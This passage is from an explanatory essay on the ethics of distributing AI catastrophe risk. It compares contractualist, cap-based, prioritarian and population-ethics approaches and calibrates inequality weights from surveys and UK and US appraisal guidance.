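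A story from the Second World War, which may not be true, supports the distinction. Pilots at an air base in the Pacific had a 75% chance of dying on their missions. Their commanders considered sending only half of them, with more bombs and too little fuel to return. This would have cut every pilot's risk of death before the selection to 50%, but the commanders rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks they were right, and that the plan would have been no better if nobody had known which planes carried the bombs. He uses a test proposed by Johann Frick, that each step must be justifiable to everyone, and sending the selected pilots to certain death fails it.

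The distinction is difficult to apply to AI. Patients at a particular hospital are doomed if a model already has a flaw that will make it shut that hospital down, but luckless if the failure depends on a chance sequence of requests. The developer may be unable to tell which is true, and it seems strange that the strength of the patients' complaints should depend on it. Steuwer accepts a similar result for vaccines, where it matters whether a fatal reaction comes from a person's genes or from a random mutation. He argues that even if physics is deterministic, not every victim is doomed, because real chances can still exist at the level at which people make choices, where a person can decide to toss a coin but not how it lands.

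The ten deaths in the revised version of Wheel remain a problem. Steuwer points out that we accept such deaths elsewhere. Suppose a vaccine would spare all 40 million Californians a two-month limp but carried a one in four million risk of death. Most people would allow it, although it would also kill ten people on average. And any Californian who could save Bob's leg by calling an ambulance would have to call it, even at a one in four million risk of being run over by it. At the time of the decision, nobody in California has a complaint as strong as Bob's.

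Steuwer also thinks that a very large number of unidentified deaths can override an individual complaint, just as many people who believe in individual rights accept that a government may violate a right to avert a catastrophe. This exception makes his view more plausible, but he doesn't say how many deaths are enough. That number could matter more than the rest of the theory in decisions about AI catastrophe.

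### Numerical caps

A cap on individual risk is much simpler. An option is admissible only if everyone's risk of death stays at or below a chosen limit, c:

rᵢ ≤ c for every person i

In the fictional example, a 2% limit allows only option 2, because option 1 leaves everyone in B at 3%. A 3% limit would allow both options and a 1% limit would allow neither, so a limit often has to be combined with another rule. A limit also takes no account of how well people's lives go, so the 2% limit would still select option 2 if B were the richer group.

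In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for most workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have to bear a risk for the wider good of society. Risks below 1 in 1,000,000 a year are considered broadly acceptable. Between these levels, those responsible must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator describes the figures as guidelines that require judgement.

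These limits are far stricter than 2%. Even a 1% risk over a decade is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public, so neither option in the example would pass.

An individual cap doesn't limit the total number of deaths. In a country of 70 million people, a risk of 1 in 10,000 for everyone would mean 7,000 expected deaths a year. The British regulator therefore has a separate criterion for society as a whole, which treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A 3% chance this decade that everyone in B would die together would be about 0.3% a year, or 15 times that limit.

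Two AI thresholds from 2025 refer only to total harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised that April, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither limits any one person's probability of death. An incident certain to kill 40 particular people would fall below both thresholds for deaths.

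A limit on the probability of extinction does cap each person's risk of dying from that cause, because extinction would kill everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each of us choose a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction we would accept for continued AI development. His own is 2%, and he argues that humanity faces many other threats that AI might save us from. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, declines to give a figure but believes that the current risk is in double digits and well above what he would accept. Others dispute that estimate. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

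Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases (0.98³⁵). Even a one-in-a-million risk of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. However, he is wary of basing a decision on that calculation alone, because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

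People also disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Scharding (2020) argues that some people could reasonably reject the thresholds that contractualists have proposed, and suggests considering the population's average attitude to risk. An average may be a sensible basis for a regulation, but it is hard to justify to people who are more cautious than average, and contractualists must justify the threshold to them too.

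### Consent to a risk that others create

Häggström asks us to imagine a taxi driver who offers to save a family five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. He compares this to OpenAI's decision about releasing GPT-5, which the company had not yet made when he wrote. The benefits of a new model are much larger than five minutes saved, and nobody knows the probability of disaster. But the driver asks his passengers, whereas OpenAI had asked few or none of the 8 billion people it might endanger.

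Häggström asks for collective consent rather than everyone's individual agreement, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Informed consent in medicine lets a patient refuse, but if every person could refuse large engineering projects, almost none would go ahead. If only some people could refuse, the rest would bear the risk without having consented.

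An election would give developers more legitimacy than they have now, but only among those who can vote. If only group A voted, its members would have good reason to choose option 1 and leave B at 3%. Even if everyone voted, the majority's consent would not remove a minority's complaint, which contractualists would still have to consider separately.

### What developers would owe to those harmed

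Compensation might answer some of these complaints. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Airlines could pay each injured person $500,000, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Either scheme would cost $5 million on average.

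Endörfer argues that Jeb should get the $500,000, and that the ex ante version can't explain why. Before the accident, both schemes are worth 50 cents to him, so he would have reason to prefer a dollar in advance if the airlines offered it. But once he has lost his arm, it would be callous to tell him that he has already received his dollar.

A defender of the ex ante version could say that Jeb is cautious and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment would still persuade him to give up the insurance. The defender could also appeal to a general duty to help people in need. If that duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it covers everything he has lost, air travel becomes acceptable under the ex post version too, and the ex ante version loses its main advantage, which is that it is less restrictive.

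Under the ex post version, full compensation can make a risky activity permissible, because the victims no longer have the strongest complaint. Endörfer sets two limits. Nobody may shoot at people's legs and pay them afterwards, because people could reject being treated that way whatever they were paid. And if paying compensation would ruin those who owe it, they can object to the activity too.

No payment compensates for death. If an activity is almost certain to kill someone, Endörfer would generally prohibit it unless banning it would cause more deaths or comparable harms, as banning ambulances might. A developer could use this exception for a medical model expected to prevent more deaths than it caused, but not for a model that mainly made office work cheaper.

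Endörfer counts a death as foreseeable only if someone is nearly certain to die. Even a 10% chance of extinction would not meet that standard, so his strict prohibition would not apply, and people's complaints might be discounted. Compensation could not make up for this lack of protection. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and a smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the developer before survivors received anything, unless the developer had already set the money aside or bought insurance.

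## Counting future people among those affected

So far, the exposure profiles have listed only people alive at the time of the decision, and the equal-welfare rule therefore ranked preventing scattered deaths above preventing extinction. But an AI catastrophe could also affect everyone who would have lived afterwards. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) cites estimates of about 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted as long as a typical mammal species, and 10⁴⁵ if digital minds settled the Milky Way. Even the smaller figure is more than 10,000 future people for each person alive today.

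A catastrophe could make future lives worse, as a permanent dictatorship would. It could change who is born, because any upheaval alters when people meet and have children. It could also prevent any future people from being born. Some ranking rules cannot account for all three effects.

| Rule | Same people, worse lives | Different people, worse lives | People who never exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarian | Yes | Only after defining the prospects of a merely possible person | Needs a critical level |
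| Additive ex post prioritarian | Yes | Yes | Needs a critical level |
| Equal-welfare | Yes | Yes | Only through the average |
| Comparing individual complaints | Yes | No | No |

The last row follows from what counts as a complaint. Someone with a life worth living can't complain about the event that led to their birth, since without it they would never have existed. People who never exist can't complain either. Greaves and MacAskill note that, on views of this kind, early extinction is in itself at worst neutral.

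Greaves and MacAskill argue that an AI takeover is different. A superintelligent system that seized power might settle other planets and keep a huge population, perhaps mostly of AIs whose well-being matters. There would then be many future people with or without a takeover, and the question would be how well they lived. To compare two such populations, some philosophers pair each person in one outcome with a person in the other, as if they were the same individual. Greaves and MacAskill expect this method to agree broadly with the utilitarian rule about AI takeover.

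### Richer descendants and locked-in misery

If living standards keep rising, future people may be much better off than anyone today. Suppose a government can raise the lifetime well-being of 100 million members of B from 40 to 44, or that of 100 million future people from 160 to 168. The utilitarian rule favours the future people, who gain twice as much. At γ = 1, the gain per person counts as follows:

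B: ln 44 − ln 40 ≈ 0.095

Future people: ln 168 − ln 160 ≈ 0.049

Helping B is now almost twice as valuable. But suppose instead that a bad AI outcome will leave the future people at 5, and the government can raise them to 7:

Future people in misery: ln 7 − ln 5 ≈ 0.336

They gain half as many units as B, but their gain counts about 3.5 times as much. If their well-being fell to zero or below, the analyst would need a different weighting function.

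Usually nobody knows which future to expect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that future people will be at 160 and a 10% chance that they will be at 5, and that a small benefit would reach them in either case. Under the additive ex post rule, its weight relative to the same benefit for a person at 40 is

0.9 × (40/160)^γ + 0.1 × (40/5)^γ

The ex ante rule uses their expected well-being, 144.5, and gives a weight of (40/144.5)^γ.

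| γ | Weight, additive ex post | Weight, ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 6.46 | 0.08 |

Under the ex post rule, giving slight priority to the worse off lowers the value of helping future people, while giving them strong priority raises it. Economists have found a similar pattern in climate policy. According to the Paris School of Economics' *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?*, a stronger preference for redistribution between generations at first weakens the case for limiting emissions, but the effect does not continue in the same direction. In *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2023) found that very low and very high inequality aversion both support immediate action.

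Preventing misery requires a different calculation from relieving it. If welfare falls from 160 to 5, each person loses 155 units, and the utilitarian rule counts that loss as equal to 7.75 deaths in B, at 20 units each. At γ = 1, the fall is as bad as five deaths in B, because most of the lost units would have gone to people who were already well off. If the good future were at 80 instead of 160, priority would slightly raise the figure, from the utilitarian 3.75 deaths to four.

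Greaves and MacAskill are more confident that giving priority to the worse off helps their case. They argue that risk aversion strengthens the reasons to prevent a catastrophe, and that ex post prioritarianism does much the same. The example shows that whether such priority helps depends on γ and on how good the alternative future would be.

However, the number of future people may matter more than their weight. On the most restrictive of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, which assumes 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives. That is 4,000 times the 0.025 lives saved by spending the same sum on bednets. Priority to the worse off would cancel that advantage only if each unit of future well-being went to people about 4,000 times as well off as the bednet recipients at γ = 1, or about 63 times as well off at γ = 2.

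The estimate of 100 lives is the weaker part of the argument. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They say that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. If the money achieved a ten-thousandth as much, bednets would rank higher even if the worse off were given no priority.

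### When a choice affects who will exist

The table's ex ante weights are based on the assumption that the same people would live in both futures. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, ask what to do when the number of people is fixed but their identities are not. In one of their cases, a couple will have one child, equally likely to be a girl or a boy. A stranger can help them move to a place where the child would have a well-being of 60 regardless of sex, or to one where a girl would have 40 and a boy 80.

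Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think the stranger should clearly choose the first place. The utilitarian rule ranks the two places equally. So does the ordinary equal-welfare rule, because only one child will ever exist, so there can be no inequality. The additive prioritarian rule ranks the first place higher, since ln 60 ≈ 4.09 is more than the average of ln 40 and ln 80, about 4.04.

But the additive rule would also reject the second place if there were only one possible child, who would end up at 40 or 81 by luck, just as it rejected Alice's gamble. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey want a rule that accepts a good gamble for one person but is more cautious when one possible person would lose and another would gain.

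Such a rule needs a way to assess the prospects of someone who may never exist. One proposal is to count non-existence as a well-being of zero. Suppose that either Jane or Kathy will exist, that each would have a life at 70, and that we can choose Jane's probability, p. The ex ante rule at γ = 1 then gives

ln(p × 70) + ln((1 − p) × 70)

This is highest when p is one half. It would still be highest at one half if Jane's life were twice as good as Kathy's, although it would then seem obviously better to ensure that Jane exists instead of Kathy. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey reject the proposal because a person who never exists has not missed a fair chance and cannot have been wronged.

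They propose looking only at the people who exist in each outcome and calculating what each could expect, given that he or she would exist. A person's score is then

m = w + J(E)

where w is how well the person's life actually goes, E is the expected well-being given existence, and J is a function that rises more and more slowly. They apply the equal-welfare rule to these scores. They don't choose a particular J, but 10 × √E shows how the rule works. A secure 60 scores 60 + 10√60 ≈ 137.5. With a girl at 40 or a boy at 80, the expected score is about 136.3, so the secure place is better. For one possible child who will be at 40 or 81, E is 60.5 in both cases and the expected score is about 138.3, so the gamble is better.

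The curve in J has much the same effect as a prioritarian weight. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey admit the similarity but say that J measures how much a person has received rather than specifying how to distribute it. In *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, Nebel rejects their answer and sketches an alternative he calls person-affecting prioritarianism. Voorhoeve later defends equality in *Equality for Prospective People*, arguing that equal life prospects matter between prospective people as well as actual ones. On that view, the girl's poorer prospects can count as an inequality even if the boy is never born.

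A person's prospect given existence matters for locked-in misery too. If the future with well-being at 5 and the future with well-being at 160 would contain entirely different people, nobody has an expected well-being of 144.5. Everyone's prospect is either 5 or 160, and ex ante prioritarian weighting of those prospects gives the same figures as the ex post rule. At γ = 1, the weight on future people rises from 0.28 to 1.03. For generations born long after a takeover, it seems far more likely that the two futures would contain different people, so the low ex ante weights in the table are hard to defend.

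### People who never exist

Extinction changes how many people ever exist, and Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey leave such changes aside. A prioritarian needs a level of well-being for each person, but someone who never exists has none. Assigning that person a level of zero doesn't work when γ = 1.

Adding up g(u) for only the people who exist is no better. At γ = 2, g(u) = −1/u, so every extra person lowers the total, even one with u = 160, and the rule would favour extinction. At γ = 1, a life adds to the total only if u is above 1, but that threshold is arbitrary, because multiplying the scale by ten would move it to what is now 0.1.

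The usual solution is a critical level, c, at which an additional life makes the world neither better nor worse. Each person who exists then contributes

g(u) − g(c)

With c = 10 and γ = 1, a future person at 160 adds ln 160 − ln 10 ≈ 2.77, as much as preventing four deaths in B. Without priority, the same life adds 150 units, as much as preventing 7.5 deaths. At γ = 2, no additional life can count for more than preventing four deaths in B, however good it is. Priority therefore makes losing a flourishing future less important relative to present deaths, but reducing the value of each future life by about half makes little difference if there are 10,000 future people for each person alive.

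Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe why c is difficult to choose for rules that add up a value for each life. If c is zero or lower, such a rule implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. If c is positive, adding some lives worth living makes the world worse. A large enough population at 5 would then be worse than a population in which everyone's life is worse than nothing.

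### The equal-welfare rule in a very large population

The equal-welfare rule has the opposite problem. Its result, e, is a kind of average, so the rule ranks 80 billion people at welfare level 60 no higher than 8 billion at the same level. It counts the loss of all future generations as bad only if they would have raised the average.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that this changes when there are enough other people whose well-being doesn't depend on the choice. They call these people the background population. If there are N of them and their equal-welfare equivalent is e₀, adding one person at u changes the average of g by approximately

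[g(u) − g(e₀)] / N

N is nearly the same under every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking. This leaves the prioritarian formula with e₀ as the critical level. Ten extra people at 160 then count about ten times as much as one. The result also applies to many theories that subtract a penalty for inequality from total or average well-being.

The background population must be large compared with everyone the choice affects. The roughly 10¹¹ humans born so far are far too few if 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake. Tarsney and Thomas also count animals, estimating at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the last 500 million years.

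They show the effect for average utilitarianism, which is the equal-welfare rule at γ = 0. In their example, 10¹⁰ present people have an average well-being of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people will have an average of 2 if there is no catastrophe. The background population is at zero and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Their figures imply the following sacrifices by present people to reduce that chance by one in a billion.

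| Background population | Share of present well-being worth giving up |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% |
| 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁰ | 2% |

With the largest background population, 10²⁰, the answer is almost the same as under a critical-level utilitarian rule. But 10²⁰ is tiny beside the 10⁴⁵ lives of a digital civilisation. For the two answers to be this close with a future of that size, the background would have to include civilisations elsewhere in the universe, and nobody knows whether there are any.

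Counting past animals as equals of humans is also controversial. Tarsney and Thomas reply that even with animals weighted by brain cells and lifespan, the background population would be around 10¹³, a thousand times the number of people alive. One could instead count only those whom a choice can still affect, but Tarsney and Thomas object that the ranking would then depend on when someone chooses, as it does when the dead are left out.

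The average well-being of all these animals is probably close to zero and may be negative. A critical level near zero would favour creating more people, but lives at or below zero rule out γ = 1.

One egalitarian rule does not approximate an additive one. It ranks everyone from worst off to best off and reduces the weight given to each person's welfare by a fixed proportion at each step. Under this rule, adding one excellent life to a large background population can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it. This happens merely because many people are already slightly better off than the person added, which Tarsney and Thomas find crazy.

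### Discounting the future without favouring the present

Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on giving well-being the same weight whenever it occurs. If later well-being counts for even modestly less, the distant future no longer dominates. Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, show that a planner can treat all generations equally and still discount heavily.

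Economists have accepted one impartial reason to discount future benefits, which is that the world may end before anyone receives them. If the probability of the world ending is p in each period, a utilitarian should discount at the rate p. Governments often discount by 1% to 5% a year, but if a 5% rate reflected only this risk, the world would have less than an even chance of surviving 14 years.

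Bommier and Zuber add aversion to catastrophe. They treat each generation as one person, give non-existence a value of zero and assume that all lives have positive value. The value of a world that lasts T generations is

(1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁) × (1 − εu₂) × … × (1 − εu_T)]

where ε is positive for a planner averse to catastrophe. As ε approaches zero, this becomes the plain sum. Exchanging the well-being of two generations that both exist doesn't change the value, so the formula has no bias towards earlier ones. If u is constant, the discount rate is

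p + (1 − p) × εu

If p is 0.01% and εu is 2%, the discount rate is about 2.01%. A small gain 100 periods from now then gets about 13% of the weight of the same gain today, compared with 99% for a utilitarian.

The value of a world cannot exceed 1/ε. In a world that lasts a very long time, the total is close to that limit, so making one generation better off adds almost nothing. A gain therefore matters mainly in worlds that end early, and only the early generations exist in those worlds. Each further period multiplies the weight of a gain by (1 − p) × (1 − εu).

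Lowering p makes short worlds rarer, but a gain still matters only in those worlds, so the relative weights of early and late generations hardly change. Bommier and Zuber explain this differently, saying that a smaller p makes extinction less likely but means that more generations are lost when it comes, and these effects offset each other. Their planner particularly wants to avoid a world in which a few generations give up most of their resources for descendants who never exist.

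This planner would rather lose the last generation for certain than face an even chance of losing the last two, and not everyone will share that preference. If ε is negative, which corresponds to a preference for risk equity, the discount rate is lower than p.

The result also has limited application to AI because Bommier and Zuber assume that the planner can't change the probability that the world ends. Their discount rate applies to sacrifices that would make later generations richer, and it can't simply be carried over to safeguards that make extinction less likely.

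## Choosing the weights and checking the ranking

A prioritarian ranking depends on γ, whichever people the analyst counts. Because γ expresses a moral judgement, no experiment can reveal its correct value. But an analyst can work out what each value would commit someone to, and compare that value with those implied by other people's choices.

### How much may leak from the bucket

In 1975, the economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. The same question works for well-being. Suppose we take one unit from a person at 80 and pass on what is left of it to a person at 40. The transfer is an improvement as long as the share lost is smaller than

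1 − (40/80)^γ

| γ | Acceptable loss, from 80 to 40 | Acceptable loss, from 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 94% |

Someone who would accept a loss of at most 30% between the first two people has a γ of about 0.5. The second column of losses can be used to check the formula. A person who accepts a 50% loss in the first case should accept 75% in the second. If that seems far too much to them, the formula with a single γ doesn't describe their view.

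### Survey estimates

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults a question of this kind. They measured well-being by life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, told respondents to treat raising someone from 2 to 3 as worth 100 points, and asked them to rate each higher step between 0 and 100. The median rating was 80 for a rise from 4 to 5, 60 for a rise from 7 to 8, and 49 for a rise from 9 to 10. Together, the answers give a γ of 0.48, which would put option 1 first in the fictional example.

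That figure may be too low, because 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense at all. Many people who struggled gave every step the same rating, and γ for this 21% was −0.10. Among people who said the questions made complete sense, γ was 0.61, which still favours option 1.

The estimate of γ also depends on which point on the scale represents a life with no value. Using only the first and last ratings, γ is about 0.47 if that point is 0 and about 0.34 if it is 1. The respondents were rating people's current satisfaction, which is different from how well a whole life goes.

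Other methods give a much higher γ. Layard and Oparina compare their results with those of Cooper and co-authors, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If a rise from 2 to 4 is worth 100, a rise from 8 to 10 is worth about 2 to 12 in Cooper's study, depending on how one combines the answers, and more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey. Cooper's values imply a γ of roughly 1.8 to 3.3, enough to put option 2 first. The direct ratings are probably a better guide, since a cautious person may turn down a gamble without giving any priority to the worse off.

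Studies of income show a similar gap. According to Layard and Oparina, estimates usually range from 0.1 to 0.5 when people judge a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one, but from 1 to over 3 when they choose between whole societies. In *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (2007), Pirttilä and Uusitalo also found that estimates from a representative survey varied greatly with how they framed the question.

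Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016), in *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, asked 913 Americans about income and health. The sample was older, whiter and better educated than the US population. In the income question, each household in the top 40% would lose $1,000 and each household in the bottom 40% would gain $1,000 or less. On average, respondents accepted a leak (the share of the money lost in the transfer) of 32%, which corresponds to an inequality aversion of 0.21 for income.

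This is hard to read as a measure of how much well-being the money would bring. The formula Cropper and colleagues used implies that the richer households had about 6.4 times the income of the poorer ones. A utilitarian who thought well-being rose with the logarithm of income would accept a leak of up to 84%, even without giving any priority to the worse off. Yet 41% of respondents refused the transfer even when nothing leaked. Some may have objected to taking money from people who had earned it. Political views made a large difference, with 88% of extremely liberal respondents accepting the transfer without a leak, compared with 16% of extremely conservative ones.

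The same people were much more averse to unequal health risks. They chose between a clean-up programme that left two regions with cancer risks of 1 and 9 and one that gave both regions the same risk. The median respondent would accept an equal risk as high as about 7.5, even though the unequal programme's average was 5. About 29% always chose equality, even when both risks were 9, which no finite inequality aversion can reproduce because it leaves one region worse off and the other no better.

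Cropper and colleagues fitted these answers with a formula that adds up a function of each person's risk. In the fictional example, any such formula that penalises unequal risks favours option 2. The two surveys therefore conflict, because people's aversion to unequal risk favours protecting B, while their moderate aversion to unequal well-being favours protecting A.

Inequality aversion for risk is a different parameter from γ, which applies to well-being, and its size can depend on how the analyst expresses the risk. Hammitt and Treich note that the Atkinson index, which Cropper and colleagues adapted, responds to proportional differences. A 3% risk of death is three times a 1% risk, but the chances of survival, 97% and 99%, are almost the same. The Kolm–Pollak index avoids this problem by using absolute differences, which are two percentage points in both cases.

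### Taxes and official weights

Economists also infer attitudes to income from tax systems. One method assumes that the government wants every taxpayer to give up the same amount of well-being. Suppose someone pays 30% of their income in tax and 40% of the last pound they earn. The elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which is the percentage by which the benefit of an extra pound falls when income rises by 1%, is then

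ln(1 − 0.40) / ln(1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.43

The result is reliable only if governments set taxes to impose equal sacrifice, and few do. Tax rates also reflect lobbying, elections and the fear that rich people will leave. Another method is to find the weights that would make the existing taxes the best possible ones. Those weights reflect both how useful money is to poorer people and any priority the government gives them.

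Some governments use an elasticity of this kind to weight costs and benefits. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, revised its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, Circular A-4, in November 2023. The revision allowed agencies to multiply a group's costs and benefits by

(group's median income / US median income)^(−1.4)

Under the revised Circular A-4, a dollar for a group with half the median income would count about 2.6 times as much as a dollar for a group at the median. The revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. In 2024, the Food and Drug Administration published the first analysis with such weights in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis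 is practical and effective* (2025). The Trump administration rescinded the revision early in 2025 and, as the economist Kenkel reports, reinstated the 2003 version.

The UK still allows weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the finance ministry's guide to appraising public spending, gives this formula:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. A group with half the national median income then gets a weight of about 2.5. Analysts must show both weighted and unweighted results so that ministers can see what difference the weights make.

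The exponent of 1.3 comes from a review of international evidence. But HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for the same elasticity and lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.5, the weight for the poorer group would be 2.8. The choice among published estimates can change the ranking of two projects, even without any extra priority for the worse off.

### Why an income elasticity is not γ

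The official exponents describe only how money becomes less useful as income rises, so a utilitarian can fully accept them. Layard and Oparina point out that economists usually explain the curve of a welfare function over income this way, which leaves the underlying function a simple sum of well-being.

If diminishing utility accounts for all of the 1.3, γ is zero. But in the fictional example we assumed that well-being rises with the square root of wealth. If the same is true of income, diminishing utility accounts for 0.5 of the exponent, and the remaining 0.8 would require a γ of 1.6. The same exponent is therefore compatible with both no priority and strong priority. An analyst who used 1.3 as γ in the formula for well-being would put option 2 first, even though a utilitarian who accepted the Treasury's exponent could still favour option 1.

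HM Treasury makes a related distinction when it discounts future benefits, using 3.5% a year at first for most benefits but only 1.5% for benefits to life and health. Part of the higher rate reflects the expectation that people will be richer and get less out of each extra pound. The Treasury leaves that part out for health because an extra year of life won't be worth less to richer people.

Income weights can also distort the value of preventing deaths. In the example, A's members are four times as wealthy as B's and would pay almost four times as much for the same reduction in risk. If incomes also differ by a factor of four, the American exponent of 1.4 gives B's dollars about seven times the weight of A's, which makes option 2 appear to be worth about 1.8 times as much as option 1. With the square-root function, a utilitarian should give B's dollars only twice the weight of A's, and option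 1 is then worth twice as much as option 2.

The income weights cancel out differences in willingness to pay only if the value of a statistical life rises with income exactly as fast as the weight falls. *Why OMB's social welfare function*, an article critical of the American weights from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), argues that current evidence doesn't support this match. Without it, applying the weights to deaths would create "inequities in protection".

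### Finding the break-even point

A decision-maker may not need an exact γ. In the fictional example, the ranking of the two options reverses at a γ of about 0.99 under the ex ante rule and exactly 1 under the additive ex post rule. Anyone who is sure that γ is below 0.9, or above 1.1, can choose an option without settling on an exact value or on one of the two rules. The Green Book calls such a reversal point a switching value and requires analysts to calculate switching values for their preferred option.

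Comparing two losses of the same proportion shows whether γ should be above or below 1. At γ = 1, a fall from 80 to 40 is as bad as a fall from 40 to 20. Someone who thinks the second fall is worse has a γ above 1, and someone who thinks the first is worse has a γ below 1. Someone who can't decide has learned that the case between the options is close.

The break-even point depends heavily on the well-being assigned to death. The table changes only the lifetime well-being of a member of B who dies.

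| B's well-being with death | Break-even γ, ex ante | Break-even γ, additive ex post |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| 30 | 1.99 | 2.92 |

With the survey estimate of 0.48 for γ, option 2 ranks first if death leaves B's members at 10, and option 1 ranks first if it leaves them at 15 or more. A low figure means that B's victims die young, so learning how old the likely victims are may be as useful as another survey about γ.

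A's losses matter in the same way. If A's members were older and death left them at 60 instead of 40, they would lose 20 units, the same as B's members. Any γ above zero would then favour option 2.

### Groups whose average hides a difference

B's average risk is 3%, but half its people may face a 1% risk and the other half 5%. An analyst who looked only at the average would then allow option 1 under a 4% cap on individual risk, although 50 million people would be above the limit. Option 2 meets the cap whether the analyst checks the average or each half, because it lowers B's average to 2%. Even if one half had no risk, the other could not be above 4%.

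Splitting the risk this way hardly affects the prioritarian rules. Under the ex ante rule, the two halves have expected lifetimes of 39.8 and 39.0 instead of 39.4, and their average weight at γ = 1 rises by about 0.01%. The split makes no difference under the additive ex post rule.

Averages cause more problems for these rules when well-being also varies. Suppose half of B would have a well-being of 20 if they survived and the other half 60, and that death halves everyone's well-being. The poorer half faces the 5% risk and the richer half the 1% risk. If option 2 cuts every risk in B by a third, most of its benefit goes to the poorer half.

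| Value of option 2, relative to option 1 | B as one group | B as two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Additive ex post, γ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Additive ex post, γ = 2 | 2.00 | 3.56 |

The split makes option 2 less attractive to a utilitarian, because the people it mostly saves have less to lose, but more attractive to someone with a γ of 2. The two effects cancel only at γ = 1.

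British transport planners face the same difficulty. The Department for Transport had developed a method for weighting the benefits of journeys by type of transport, purpose and distance, because its models already contain those categories. *Distribution Incidence Research* (Batley, 2026), a study for the department, objects that rich and poor people make the same kinds of journey. Giving all journeys of the same kind one average weight therefore hides the income differences that the weights were meant to reflect. The study recommends splitting travellers by income directly, but found only a handful of British transport models that do so.

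Dividing people into ever smaller groups does not help when the evidence for each group is weak. Batley also found that British data on travellers' incomes are not detailed enough for the finer categories. Researchers have barely estimated the risks of AI catastrophe by country, so an analyst can probably defend using at most a few groups that differ clearly in well-being or access to protection.

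### Rankings that survive uncertainty about risk

An analyst who doesn't know the risks can look for conclusions that hold across all plausible estimates. Under the utilitarian and additive rules, the ranking depends on how far each option lowers the risk, not on its starting level. Suppose option 1 still lowers A's risk by one percentage point, but the effect of option 2 on B is uncertain.

| Reduction in B's risk under option 2 | Break-even γ, additive ex post |
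|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 2 |
| 1 percentage point | 1 |
| 1.5 percentage points | 0.42 |
| 2 percentage points | 0 |

If the true figure could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2 points, option 2 comes first throughout the range only when γ is above 2. If better evidence about the safeguard narrowed the range to between 0.8 and 1.25 points, option 1 would come first for anyone with a γ below 0.68, and option 2 for anyone above 1.32. The ranking would still depend on the true figure only for values of γ between those two.

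The analyst should not vary the estimates independently if they depend on the same unknown. For example, B's 3% risk and A's 1% risk could both come from the single catastrophe described earlier, which had a 5% probability. Suppose option 1 would save the fifth of A who would otherwise die in it, and option 2 would cut B's death rate from three fifths to two fifths. If the catastrophe's probability is 1% instead of 5%, each option lowers its group's risk by 0.2 percentage points instead of one, but the break-even γ under the additive rule is still 1. Experts who disagree widely about the probability of the catastrophe can therefore still agree on which option to choose.

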